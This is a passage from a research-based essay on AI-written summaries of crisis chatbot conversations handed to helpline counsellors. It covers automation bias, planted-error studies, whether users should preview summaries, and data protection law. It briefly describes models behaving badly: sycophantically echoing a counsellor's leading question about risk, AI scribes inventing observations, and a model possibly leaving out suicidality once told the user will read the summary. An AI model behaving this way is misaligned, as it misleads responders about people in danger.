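Links and quotations help counsellors only if they check them. The nearest evidence from helplines comes from Tech Matters, the nonprofit that makes Aselo, software that helplines use for calls and chats. Its paper *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes a trial of a button that produces an editable three-paragraph summary after a conversation. Counsellors rated about 60% of the summaries and called 81% of those "very accurate". They edited some summaries but often used them largely unchanged.

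These ratings come from the developer's own report, and they don't show that counsellors compared the summaries with the transcripts. Counsellors left about 40% of the summaries unrated, so just under half of the total received the rating "very accurate". When counsellors marked a summary as inaccurate, it was usually because the conversation had been too short to fill three paragraphs. Anyone can see that fault at a glance, unlike a remark missing from the middle of a long chat.

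The time counsellors spent on paperwork after a chat also fell slightly, and more of them finished in under 30 seconds. An adult reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute can read 120 words in that time. Some of those counsellors may therefore not have finished reading a three-paragraph summary, though the quickest cases may also have been the shortest chats. But they had just taken part in the conversation, unlike a colleague who opens the summary on the next shift.

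Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied a different kind of AI-generated text, draft replies, on a WhatsApp crisis line in India. Counsellors could ask an AI copilot for a draft, then send, edit or discard it. Over seven months, 108 counsellors using the copilot sent 94,209 messages and substantially edited the draft for 27,778 of them (29.5%). The other 70.5% seems to include messages for which the counsellor rejected the draft and wrote something else, so it isn't quite an acceptance rate.

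The researchers counted an edit as substantial if the draft and the sent message scored 0.9 or less on BLEU, a measure of shared runs of words. By the standard formula, changing one word in the middle of a 40-word message gives a score of about 0.93. If a counsellor corrected only a wrong "not", the edit might therefore not count as substantial.

Most edits changed a message's conversational style. Counsellors removed a question in 55% of edited messages and cut a statement of empathy in 33.5%. They made the message more specific in 16.5%. Some of those edits may have corrected facts, but the researchers had no category for correcting an error. In interviews, counsellors also said the copilot helped them notice things they had overlooked. For one of them, learning that a client's husband was absent changed their whole understanding of the case.

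The copilot drafted replies rather than summaries. Each counsellor had the client's messages on the same screen and was about to send the text as their own, which gives people more reason to check it than a note from elsewhere. The study shows how counsellors treat machine text in those conditions, but not whether they would notice that a summary had left out a suicide attempt. More than half of the interviewees worried that relying on the copilot would erode their skills.

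### Deciding from a summary, the source or both

A few experiments have compared people who had a summary with people who had the source. *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* (2013) reported that clinicians answered 80% of key questions correctly from computer-generated summaries and 75% from the full records, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Verma and colleagues ran a similar test with summaries written by a language model. Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about the heart failure history of eight patients, using only the records for some patients and both the records and the summary for others. With the records alone, they got 88.1% right in an average of 10.3 minutes. With both, they got 86.7% right in 9.5 minutes, and neither difference was statistically significant. When they had both, they relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions.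 Physicians who relied on it alone for more questions finished sooner and were no less accurate.

The result is encouraging in one respect, because busy professionals stopped opening the source for most questions with no measurable harm. But the team designed both the summaries and the questions around heart failure. A doctor who knows to look for a patient's usual weight will notice if the summary omits it, whereas nobody reading about Ruth would know to look for a dog. The test also involved only eight physicians, and the researchers planted no errors in the summaries.

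### Planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research and describes a medical experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

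A summary makes no explicit recommendation, so the closest parallel is an experiment with text. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained a planted error, either a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it adequately, and Medical Economics adds that all but one sent at least one faulty reply. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

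Those doctors caught a given error about a quarter to a third of the time. If 10 in every 100 crisis summaries contained a serious error, and counsellors caught errors at the same rate, about seven would still get through. Counsellors might catch more, since the doctors were answering invented messages and had nothing at stake. But the doctors could see the patient's message beside the draft, and a counsellor who can't open the chat has no way to catch an omission.

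Evidence from real drafts suggests that people filter out obvious errors but let subtle ones through. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the drafts that clinicians chose to use averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 before selection. But a larger share of the remaining errors were failures of clinical reasoning, such as not telling a patient to seek urgent care. The researchers point out that a busy clinician would have to look beyond the message to notice these. A responder would likewise have to look beyond the summary to notice that nobody asked Ruth about suicide plans.

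Trust seems to reduce checking. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for documents at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70% of the output line by line, and 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Users with more trust in the tools checked less. People may overstate how carefully they check, so the real share of output checked could be lower.

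People may stay alert when a tool makes frequent, visible mistakes. The Dutch family doctors whom van Linschoten and colleagues interviewed adjusted nearly every summary because the AI scribe regularly got the physical examination wrong, and one doctor still kept separate notes. As models improve, users will see fewer mistakes that remind them to check. A counsellor could read hundreds of accurate summaries before one that omits a suicide attempt, much as the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

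Checking still helps a great deal when people do it properly. The review *For the record* cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Omissions remained the hardest errors to find.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered patients' questions about cataract surgery, sometimes by editing a draft directly and sometimes by telling the model what to change. Telling the model took less effort but introduced new errors. A counsellor who asks the model to add a missing detail should therefore reread the whole summary.

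Links to the source alone may not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect. In another study it cites, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. Links could likewise make a summary look well supported to a counsellor who never opens them. A service could log how often counsellors open the links, and could occasionally include summaries with planted errors, based on invented chats, in training shifts.

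### Accurate summaries that steer decisions

A summary can influence a responder even when it contains no error to catch. Goodman, Yi and Morgan made this argument about medical records in a JAMA Network viewpoint in January 2024. According to This Week Health's *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* (2024), differences between summaries could affect clinicians' decisions. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) reports that the three were concerned that AI summary tools lacked oversight by the US Food and Drug Administration.

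The order of facts in a summary could affect how soon a counsellor responds. One version of Ruth's summary might open with headaches, poor sleep and a sister arriving on Saturday, and end with the papers, the dog and the earlier attempt, while another gives the same facts in reverse. Both would score the same for faithfulness and completeness, and every claim in both could link to a message. But a counsellor with 20 chats waiting, who reads only the first line of each summary, might call Ruth tonight if the earlier attempt comes first and tomorrow if the headaches do.

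Goodman and colleagues want standards that go beyond accuracy. According to EHRIntelligence, these would include stress tests for small errors with clinical consequences and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to expect. Kahl and colleagues found one such small error in an AI chart summary, which described a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe". Sycophancy resembles the problem with labels at CLPsych. If a counsellor asks the model "She's low risk, isn't she?", it may write a summary saying that she is.

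The viewpoint presents an argument rather than an experiment, but some evidence is consistent with it. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes a simulation in which the replies doctors wrote on their own differed significantly in content from both the AI's drafts and the replies doctors wrote with its help. The researchers took this as a sign of anchoring, in which people's judgment shifts towards the first version they see. The AI's errors tended to concern a case's urgency rather than medical facts. Some psychiatrists Bokhari and colleagues interviewed also worried about anchoring. The scribe they had tried sometimes invented observations, for instance by describing a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't.

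Goodman and colleagues also call for clinical tests of the benefits and harms before summary tools become widely available. A helpline could run a small version of such a test by giving counsellors two accurate summaries of the same chat and seeing whether they make the same decision.

### When to read the whole conversation

The simplest remedy for a doubtful summary is to read the source, but that takes time. Tech Matters reports that helpline conversations sometimes last for hours. Suppose a long chat has 100 exchanges, in which the person writes 30 words at a time and the chatbot answers with 150. At 240 words a minute:

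| What the counsellor reads | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A short summary | 100 | 25 seconds |
| Five linked messages, each with the chatbot message before it | 900 | Just under 4 minutes |
| Everything the person wrote | 3,000 | 12.5 minutes |
| The whole chat | 18,000 | 75 minutes |

If 20 such chats were waiting, reading them all in full would take 25 hours, most of it spent on the chatbot's replies. A service could cut this to about four hours by hiding each reply until the counsellor needs it to understand a user's answer.

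A counsellor who has already decided to call Ruth tonight doesn't need to spend 75 minutes reading the chat first. The linked messages are enough to begin with, and the counsellor can correct the summary during the call. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a paper on AI interviews before medical appointments, recommends that clinicians confirm important details with the patient for this reason. If two people are on shift, one can read the chat while the other makes the call.

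Deciding not to call is the greater danger, because there is then no conversation that could reveal a mistake. Before a counsellor closes a case or leaves someone until tomorrow, they should at least read everything the person wrote. Following this rule takes a lot of time, because most cases look mild. On the text service that Broadbent and colleagues studied, counsellors rated about 85% of conversations as low risk. At that rate, they would have to read 17 of the 20 waiting chats in full, which would take more than three and a half hours. Sending each of those people a short message to ask how they are would often be quicker.

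Reading the full conversation is also worth the time before anyone sends police or an ambulance to a person who hasn't asked for them, unless the danger is too immediate to wait. It is worth doing when nobody can reach the person, since the chat is then the only account of them. It also makes sense when a quotation in the summary doesn't match the conversation, when the summary contradicts itself, or when the person says on the phone that the summary is wrong.

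Services could also have someone read a random sample of chats in full after the shift, when nobody is waiting. The sample has to include chats whose summaries seemed fine, because otherwise reviewers would miss the omissions that nobody suspected.

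## Whether the person should review the summary first

User preview means showing the person the summary, for correction or consent, before a responder receives it. Ruth knows what she wrote on Tuesday night, so she could catch mistakes that a counsellor who hasn't seen the chat would miss. The nearest evidence comes from patients who read their own medical notes, carers who judged an imaginary social care assessment, and people who had used chatbots in a crisis, but none of these studies tested a preview of a crisis summary.

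### Four powers

"Reviewing" a summary can mean any of four things:

- **Seeing:** the person reads the summary but can't change it.
- **Correcting:** the person changes or removes a claim.
- **Adding:** the person attaches a comment or a missing fact, and the original text stays.
- **Vetoing:** the person stops the summary from going out.

A service can grant some of these powers without the others. Suppose the summary includes the line "put her papers in order". If Ruth can correct the summary, she can remove that line, and the counsellor will never know about the papers. If she can only add to it, she might write "just bills, because of the move", and the counsellor will see both the remark and her explanation. Software can also show removed text crossed out, so that the counsellor can still read it.

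The argument for user preview has four premises:

1. The person knows what they meant.
2. They can spot errors in the summary.
3. They have a claim over what other people learn about them.
4. They will trust the responder more if they have seen what the responder knows.

What Ruth knows and notices is a reason to let her correct the summary or add to it. Only her claim over what is disclosed is a reason to let her veto it. Letting her see the summary may be enough to build trust.

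### Whether people spot the errors

Ruth can explain what she meant about her papers, though she may not know what she will do next. Her comments may describe how she feels on Wednesday morning rather than what she meant on Tuesday night, so the software should timestamp each one.

Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, surveyed patients at three American health systems who could read their doctors' notes online. They invited 136,815 people, and 29,656 responded. Of those, 22,889 had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes. In this group, 21.1% had found a mistake, and 42.3% of the patients who had found one considered the worst one they found serious. That is about 9% of the 22,889.

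One patient complained that a cardiologist kept recording symptoms as "denied" without ever having asked about them. Ruth could object to "denies intent" for the same reason. Another patient found no mention of the severe low blood pressure they had discussed at the visit. The person who raised a subject is well placed to notice when a summary omits it.

The 21.1% is a share of patients, not notes, and it rose from 9.9% among those who had read one note to 27.0% among those who had read four or more. Bell and colleagues didn't check the reported mistakes against the records, and some may have been disagreements with the doctor. Patients with a master's degree or doctorate were about twice as likely to report a mistake as those who hadn't gone beyond high school (25.6% and 12.0%). Doctors probably don't make twice as many mistakes in notes about more educated patients, so a preview may work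 best for confident readers.

Mental health patients seem to find more problems in their records than other patients do. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* (Fagerlund, Bärkås and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 6,157 mental health patients through the national patient portals of Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Of these, 47.9% had found an error in their records and 35.5% had found something missing. *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record* (Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues, 2023) used the Swedish responses and found that 50.7% of mental health patients reported an error, compared with 36.0% of other respondents. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and again nobody checked the patients' reports.

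Many people who find a mistake don't try to get it fixed. In the four-country survey, 46.5% of people who found an error or omission did nothing about it. *Speaking up about patient-perceived serious visit note errors* (Lam, Bourgeois and Dong, 2021) found that only about half of the patients and families who noticed a serious mistake reported it. A button beside each line of a summary would take less effort than calling a clinic, but Ruth would have to use it late at night, after a conversation that may have exhausted her.

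She also has more reason to fix some errors than others. If the summary invented a suicide plan, she would probably object at once. If it contained the false "denies intent", she might leave it alone, because the mistake makes her look safe and may keep people away. A preview will therefore probably correct more invented signs of risk than missing ones. The patient surveys can't test this, because their respondents risked little by reporting a mistake to researchers.

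### A say in who gets to know

*Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness* describes people who had talked to a family doctor about suicide and worried about losing control once they had spoken. The doctor might call a crisis team or a relative, and the patient couldn't decide who would find out. Letting the person veto the summary would give back some of that control.

The strength of Ruth's claim depends partly on who will read the summary. She may never meet the counsellor, but her sister could think of the earlier attempt whenever they see each other. If the counsellor receives the summary either way, letting Ruth veto only her sister's copy is much less risky than letting her veto both.

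The main objection to letting the person review the summary first is that she might use that control to hide danger. In the surveys behind *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, about 37% of Americans who had experienced suicidality had not told their clinician. Fear of what happens next is a common motive. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients in which 70% of those who hid suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalization. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. A woman in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, had played down thoughts of harming herself because she expected to be committed. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* held back from a counsellor because they did not know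 the local reporting laws. About a quarter of the young people in *Non-disclosing youth* doubted that a professional would keep the information confidential.

All of these people were deciding what to tell a professional, whereas Ruth has already confided in the chatbot, possibly because she thought no person would read it. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. A third chose the chatbot because they feared that a person would judge them, and 26% because they didn't want to burden anyone. Someone like that may not realise until they see the preview that a person is about to read what they wrote. If the preview lets them delete lines, they can still withhold it.

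The same fear is also an argument for preview, because people who expect to check the summary may tell the chatbot more. Let *D* be the share of people in danger who disclose it in the chat, and *r* the share of those who then remove it from the summary:

share whose danger reaches the responder = D × (1 − r)

Suppose 60% of people would disclose danger without a preview and 70% with one. If the preview allows deletion, it gets more of these disclosures to the responder only if 0.7 × (1 − *r*) is more than 0.6, where *r* is the share of disclosers who delete the signal of danger. That share must be below one in seven. Nobody yet knows the real shares. If people can add but not delete, *r* is zero, though the preview may increase disclosure by less because people have less control.

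### Trust and the survey of carers

Patients who read their notes mostly report more trust. In each of the four countries that Fagerlund and colleagues studied, at least 69% agreed that access to the record helped them trust their clinicians. Yet 34.8% of all respondents had felt offended by something they read. Research listed by OpenNotes found that patients who notice inaccuracies often have less confidence in the clinician. A preview full of errors could therefore make Ruth distrust the counsellor before they have spoken, even though a model made the mistakes. Inviting corrections and then ignoring them may be even worse. One patient in Bell and colleagues' survey switched clinicians after theirs refused to accept that a note was wrong.

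In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a human check makes automated notes seem fairer. They recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each carer read about Alex, who becomes tearful during an assessment for social care. In one version, the social worker types notes. In the others, software records the meeting and writes a summary, which the social worker either checks and corrects or uses unchecked. The carers rated the process from 1 to 5.

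| Statement | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex had enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| The process was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| It treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| It respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

When the social worker checked the summary, the scores for control and transparency did not differ significantly from those for typed notes. Carers still thought the software was worse for privacy and treated Alex less like a person.

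In the experiment, the social worker did all the checking and Alex never saw the summary. The results are therefore good evidence that people want a human to check automated notes, but they don't show whether Alex should also check them. In their comments, some carers said the person should receive a copy and make corrections, and one wanted the person to be able to accept or reject the summary. The carers were judging an invented case that was not an emergency, and they knew when the summary hadn't been checked, which a real client might never find out.

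### Reading a summary during a crisis

Waiting for Ruth to open the summary is a much bigger problem with preview than the few seconds she needs to read it. Her chat has ended, and she may not look at her phone again that night. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 16% of respondents went to sleep after talking to the chatbot. If the service waits for Ruth's approval, the summary may reach nobody until morning. A time limit would reduce the delay, and sending the summary at once with the label "Ruth hasn't seen this" would remove it.

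Reading the summary could also distress Ruth. "Possible preparation for suicide" is hard to read about oneself, especially if she hadn't thought of the dog and the papers in that way. Estimates of how often notes offend people vary widely. Fagerlund and colleagues found 34.8%, compared with under 10% in two smaller studies, but one of those covered only psychotherapy notes and the other included only patients whom clinicians had judged suitable. *Sharing Clinical Notes and Electronic Health Records*, a review of research in mental health care, reports that some people feel more validated when they read their notes. In one study it covers, 108 of 115 participants thought letting people read therapy notes online was a good idea. These findings don't show whether reading a summary makes suicidal thoughts better or worse that night. Until someone measures that, it seems wise to show Ruth mostly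 her own words and keep the model's interpretation short.

Crisis can impair judgement too. A clinical psychologist in *Mental Health Care Professionals' Appraisal of Patients' Use of Web-Based Access* objected to writing notes with patients who have developmental disorders, because after half an hour they are too overstimulated to reflect on what happened. Panic, alcohol or psychosis could have a similar effect. But impairment is rarely total, so Ruth might be unable to weigh the consequences of a veto and still know that her sister is coming on Saturday, not Sunday. Impaired judgement is therefore a stronger objection to letting people veto the summary than to letting them add facts.

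*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* examines agreements in which people set out, while they are well, how professionals should treat them in a later crisis. Participants in the German study thought these agreements could give people a say in their treatment, provided professionals kept to them. A chatbot could similarly let users choose in advance who may receive a summary and whether they want to see it first. Like Trusted Contact, this would help only people who open the settings.

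Someone else may see the summary when the person reviews it. For 40% of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, the crisis began with a distressing event in a relationship, and one had no support except the boyfriend who was part of the problem. A partner can read a summary over someone's shoulder in seconds, while a long chat takes time to search. The partner might also edit or veto the summary. Among the mental health patients whom Fagerlund and colleagues surveyed, 3.1% reported that family, friends or others had demanded access to their records, and 10.7% that somebody had seen records they didn't want to share. The software could send a neutral notification and keep the summary closed until the user taps it, but this gives little protection if the other person has the phone.

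### Notes written for the person, or with them

Knowing that the person will read a summary can change what goes into it. *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) compared 453 notes written before patients at three German psychiatric clinics could read their notes with 423 written afterwards. Raters scored the language of each note on 16 features, from 1 (absent) to 3 (present). The average score for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21, while the average for language that allowed for more than one point of view rose from 1.13 to 1.34. In Ruth's case, the note might give two possible reasons why the dog left.

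But three of the ten clinicians the team interviewed deliberately left things out of the notes that patients could read, such as suicidality or worries about a coming crisis. One psychologist described emphasising risks for colleagues and strengths for patients. The clinicians also kept their usual internal records, so colleagues could still check those for anything missing from the patient's version. The study excluded patients who were suicidal at the time, for whom such omissions would matter most.

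A language model might make the same adjustment if its instructions mention that the user will read the summary. The developer could avoid this by having the model write a gentle version for Ruth and a franker one for the counsellor, but Ruth would then be approving a text the counsellor never reads, which defeats the purpose of asking her.

Some clinics go further and write notes jointly with the person. *Grounding co‐writing* defends the practice as fairer, since the professional usually decides how to describe the patient. *Impact of Collaborative Documentation on Completeness and Length of Clinical Notes* compared 1,875 notes by nine providers at a community mental health clinic from before and after they began writing with clients. Six of the ten sections of the notes grew longer, but the odds that sections about the client's feelings contained anything fell to about a hundredth of their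 earlier level. The comparison doesn't explain why. Clinicians may have found it awkward to type about feelings in front of the client, or the clinic may have started using its form differently. If joint writing had the same effect on a crisis summary, the summary would still mention the sister's arrival but might omit Ruth's "probably".

Joint writing can also distract from the conversation. In *Documenting care together with patients*, nurses expected it to make records more accurate and reduce duplicated work, but when they tried it, some had trouble concentrating on what the patient was telling them. Almost all of the 61 patients interviewed were comfortable with it, though only about half considered it important to know what the nurse wrote.

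### Control as a way to reach someone

Letting people review the summary first may also help because those who feel in control could be more willing to accept help. None of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline after the chat, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, but 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. The researchers propose "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user choose someone to contact and decide what to say. They acknowledge that these may be unsuitable when someone needs help immediately. They also want users to be able to delete their crisis data and control how long a company keeps it.

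The group was small and had mostly liked using chatbots, and only four described active suicidal thoughts. Their experience suggests how to approach someone who is wary of people, but it is weak evidence about someone in immediate danger.

In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue for design principles based on similar ideas, but report no experiment. Many of the paper's contributors also worked on the survey, and several have been employed by Microsoft, which makes a chatbot. The principles call for chatbots to ask directly about risk, choose the next step together with the user, and be open about privacy. They also call for chatbots to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user pushes back. A recommendation leaves the decision to the user, so this principle doesn't settle whether a company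 may send Ruth's summary after she has refused.

### What data protection law provides

Data protection law gives people rights over a record that already exists, but no general right to approve it before somebody else reads it. Fagerlund and colleagues note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them and get access to it. Article 16 also gives them the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by a supplementary statement, which is close to the power to add to the summary. An organisation normally has a month to respond, so this right may help Ruth correct her file, but too late for Tuesday night.

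The GDPR does not always require consent either. For example, OpenAI's legal basis for handling trusted contacts' own details is its "legitimate interests" in providing safety features, and it may rely on "vital interests" when someone's life is in imminent danger.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA gives patients a right to review their medical records. According to Bärkås and colleagues, the 21st Century Cures Act has also required health organisations since April 2021 to offer online access to clinicians' notes, except psychotherapy notes. Both laws were written for health care, so they may not cover a summary by a general-purpose chatbot company.

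### Five designs for Ruth's chat

| Design | What Ruth can do | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preview | See, correct, add and veto before anyone reads it | Her control, and her account of what she meant | Speed, and any risk signal she removes |
| Additions without deletion | See the summary and attach comments | The risk signals, with her explanation beside them | Her control over disclosure |
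| A message she writes | Choose every word and the recipient | Her voice and privacy | Whatever she leaves out, and any contact if she can't face writing |
| Notice after sending | See the summary once the counsellor has it, then comment | Speed, and a chance to fix mistakes before the next call | Her say before the first call |
| No preview in immediate danger | Nothing until help is on its way | Speed when minutes matter | Her control, and a chance to stop a false alarm |

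If Ruth gets a full preview of the short abstractive summary, she might remove the mention of her earlier attempt because it was years ago, but leave in "denies intent". The counsellor would then read about work stress, poor sleep and a visit from a sister, and might reasonably wait until Thursday to call. Full preview is better suited to a summary for her sister, because Ruth has a stronger claim to keep things from her family and the counsellor can still act.

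If she can add comments to the summary but not delete anything, she might write beside the line about the dog, "He's next door until I find a flat that takes pets." That is useful if true, and the counsellor can ask about it. If she writes something like "I was just being dramatic," the counsellor should weigh it as a new remark and still keep the earlier one.

Ruth could also text her sister, "Rough week. Any chance you could come before Saturday?" The message would score close to zero for completeness as a summary, but it might work better than any of the others as a handoff, because it reaches the right person and makes clear what she should do next. A counsellor couldn't rely on it alone, since it contains no sign of danger. The chatbot could help Ruth with the wording, as in Ajmani and colleagues' bridge conversations, but should let her decide whether to send it.

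When Ruth has stopped replying, the natural choice is to notify her after sending the summary. Unlike the notice in Trusted Contact, this one would include a summary for her to check.

Skipping the preview seems reasonable when the user is in immediate danger, but someone has to decide when that is the case. If a model decides, it could wrongly report an overdose and then skip the preview that would have let the user correct the error. A human reviewer should therefore check the relevant messages before the service skips the preview, unless even that would take too long.

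Ruth's chat is worrying, but nothing in it shows that she is about to act. A sensible design would send the counsellor the summary at once, with a note that Ruth hasn't seen it, and offer her the same text to comment on. Anything for her sister would wait for Ruth's approval. Since this takes away her veto over what the counsellor reads, the chatbot should tell users at the start that a counsellor may see a summary. Some people will disclose less after that warning, but Ruth would know before she mentioned the dog that a counsellor might read about it.
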